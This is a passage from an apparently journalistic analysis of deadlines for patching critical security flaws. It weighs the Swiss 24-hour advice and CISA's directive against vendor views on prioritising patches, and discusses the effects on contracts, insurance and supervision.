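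The product also covers Windows, macOS and Linux computers, as well as a range of applications. This would help with a public web server. But VPN gateways are among the systems for which the Swiss deadline matters most, and many don't let customers install additional software.

### Aimed at the wrong flaws

Other vendors have been more concerned about which flaws to patch first than about the length of the deadline. TechFinitive's *CISA issues guidance on how organisations can handle the "Patch Apocalypse"* collected their comments on CISA's August guidance. Their argument applies to any deadline based on severity, including the Swiss one, although they were not responding to a particular deadline.

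The number of patches has been growing. Michael Dear, an IT manager, wrote that large software makers used to release a few dozen patches a month, which his team would sort through and install. He wrote that Google and Adobe have since moved to weekly or fortnightly releases, and that Microsoft now releases about a thousand patches a month. Even if only 1% of those were urgent, his team would have ten emergencies a month from Microsoft alone.

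Todd Schell, a product manager at Ivanti, said that administrators need to sort patches to find the flaws that require immediate attention. He would prioritize flaws that are known to be exploited, have been disclosed, are linked to known malware, appear in the KEV catalog, are internet-facing, or need no login. Ivanti sells patching software and also makes products that attackers often target, such as the Sentry gateway.

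Schell's criteria would cover a medium-severity flaw that attackers are already exploiting on a public server, which the Swiss deadline does not cover. They would also have covered the Ivanti Sentry flaw on the day of the patch, before anyone had reported an attack, because Sentry is exposed to the internet and the exploit needed no login. But a flaw counts as urgent if it meets any one of his criteria. Nearly every flaw on a public web server is exposed to the internet, so nearly every patch would be urgent. For such systems, Schell's test is broader than the Swiss rule and would create more work.

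"A long vulnerability list doesn't tell defenders what an attacker can reach," said Piyush Sharma, chief executive of the security vendor Tuskira. He praised CISA for looking at exposure, exploitation, automation and impact, and wanted organizations to also check which flaws open a real path to their critical systems, which existing defenses would block that path and whether a patch closes it.

That kind of analysis can save a large organization a lot of unnecessary patching, but it takes time. For a critical flaw in a public gateway, a team could easily spend longer on the analysis than on installing the patch. The Swiss rule avoids this because it depends on two questions that an administrator can usually answer within minutes. Sharma's approach is better suited to internal systems, where the Swiss notice sets no deadline and a flaw may matter only in combination with others.

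Nick Tausek of Swimlane, which sells security automation, commented on a different CISA document about two simulated attacks. One security team caught the intrusion early and contained it. The other also had defenses, but its alarms were badly tuned and its processes disconnected, so the testers could move much more freely. This matters for patching deadlines because both teams had an intruder inside whom no patch would have removed. It also fits Hartmann's remark that agents can be conspicuous. A company that puts all its effort into meeting a 24-hour deadline and never checks its alarms would be no better off once an agent had guessed a password.

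### The software makers' share of the work

A deadline for installing patches puts the work on customers, although the software makers wrote the faulty code. One could object that governments should pressure the makers instead. The vendors TechFinitive quoted didn't raise this objection, and most have little reason to, since they earn money by helping customers cope with patches.

Even so, some large makers now use AI to find and close flaws in their own products more quickly, according to Corriere del Ticino. More frequent releases also shorten the time a finished fix waits to be released. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait is about 15 days with monthly releases and three and a half days with weekly ones.

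Customers bear part of the burden of this improvement. Scheduled releases alone can start a 24-hour deadline 12 times a year for a product updated monthly and 52 times for one updated weekly. Better code would reduce both the risk and the work, but it would not fix flaws in software that companies already run. Switzerland's planned Cybersecurity Act, which is to set rules for digital products, will therefore complement customers' deadlines rather than replace them, at least for some years.

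### Contracts, insurance and supervision

The American rule has already begun to affect contracts. CISA requires each agency to review its relevant contracts with the official responsible for them and determine what needs to change. According to Petrunov, a company that supplies office furniture almost certainly doesn't have to meet the deadlines, but a company that hosts an application for an agency does if its contract obliges it to follow federal security directives, or if the agency amends the contract to include this one.

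If a cloud provider has a FedRAMP certificate, the agency works through FedRAMP to make sure the service complies. Otherwise, the agency has to deal with the provider directly, hold it to the same requirements and document any deviations. In both cases, the agency remains responsible for knowing which of its systems run in the cloud.

Petrunov also expects CISA's guidance to affect organizations with no federal contracts, because auditors, insurers and customers "may" treat it as a benchmark. This is plausible, since CISA's directives have influenced private companies before. But he names no insurer that has changed its terms, and Action1 would benefit if insurers did, because its software produces reports that customers can show auditors.

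Supervision could become stricter as well. On the day CISA issued the directive, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have CISA work with industry and regulators to modernize cyber defenses. CISA also strongly urged state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators to adopt similar rules. Neither step requires anyone outside the federal government to patch within three days.

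| Effect | Status |
|---|---|
| US agencies review contracts with suppliers | The directive requires it |
| Certified cloud providers come under new rules on 7 December 2026 | FedRAMP decided this in June |
| Other federal suppliers have to patch within three days | Depends on each contract |
| Auditors, insurers and customers use CISA's deadlines as a benchmark | Petrunov's prediction |
| Swiss insurers or customers demand patching within 24 hours | Hypothetical |

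The last row could still become important, because a contract can make the Swiss advice binding without any new law. Suppose an insurer asks on its application form whether a firm installs critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. The firm answers yes, misses a patch over a long weekend and is breached on the third day. It has broken no Swiss law, but the insurer may dispute the payout.

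A contract clause based on the 24-hour recommendation would have to be more precise than the agency was. It would need to count the 24 hours from the release of the update for the product in question, specify the severity score that makes a flaw critical, and specify whether a mitigation is enough. The last point matters especially to small firms, because blocking an attack on a Saturday is often possible when installing the patch isn't.
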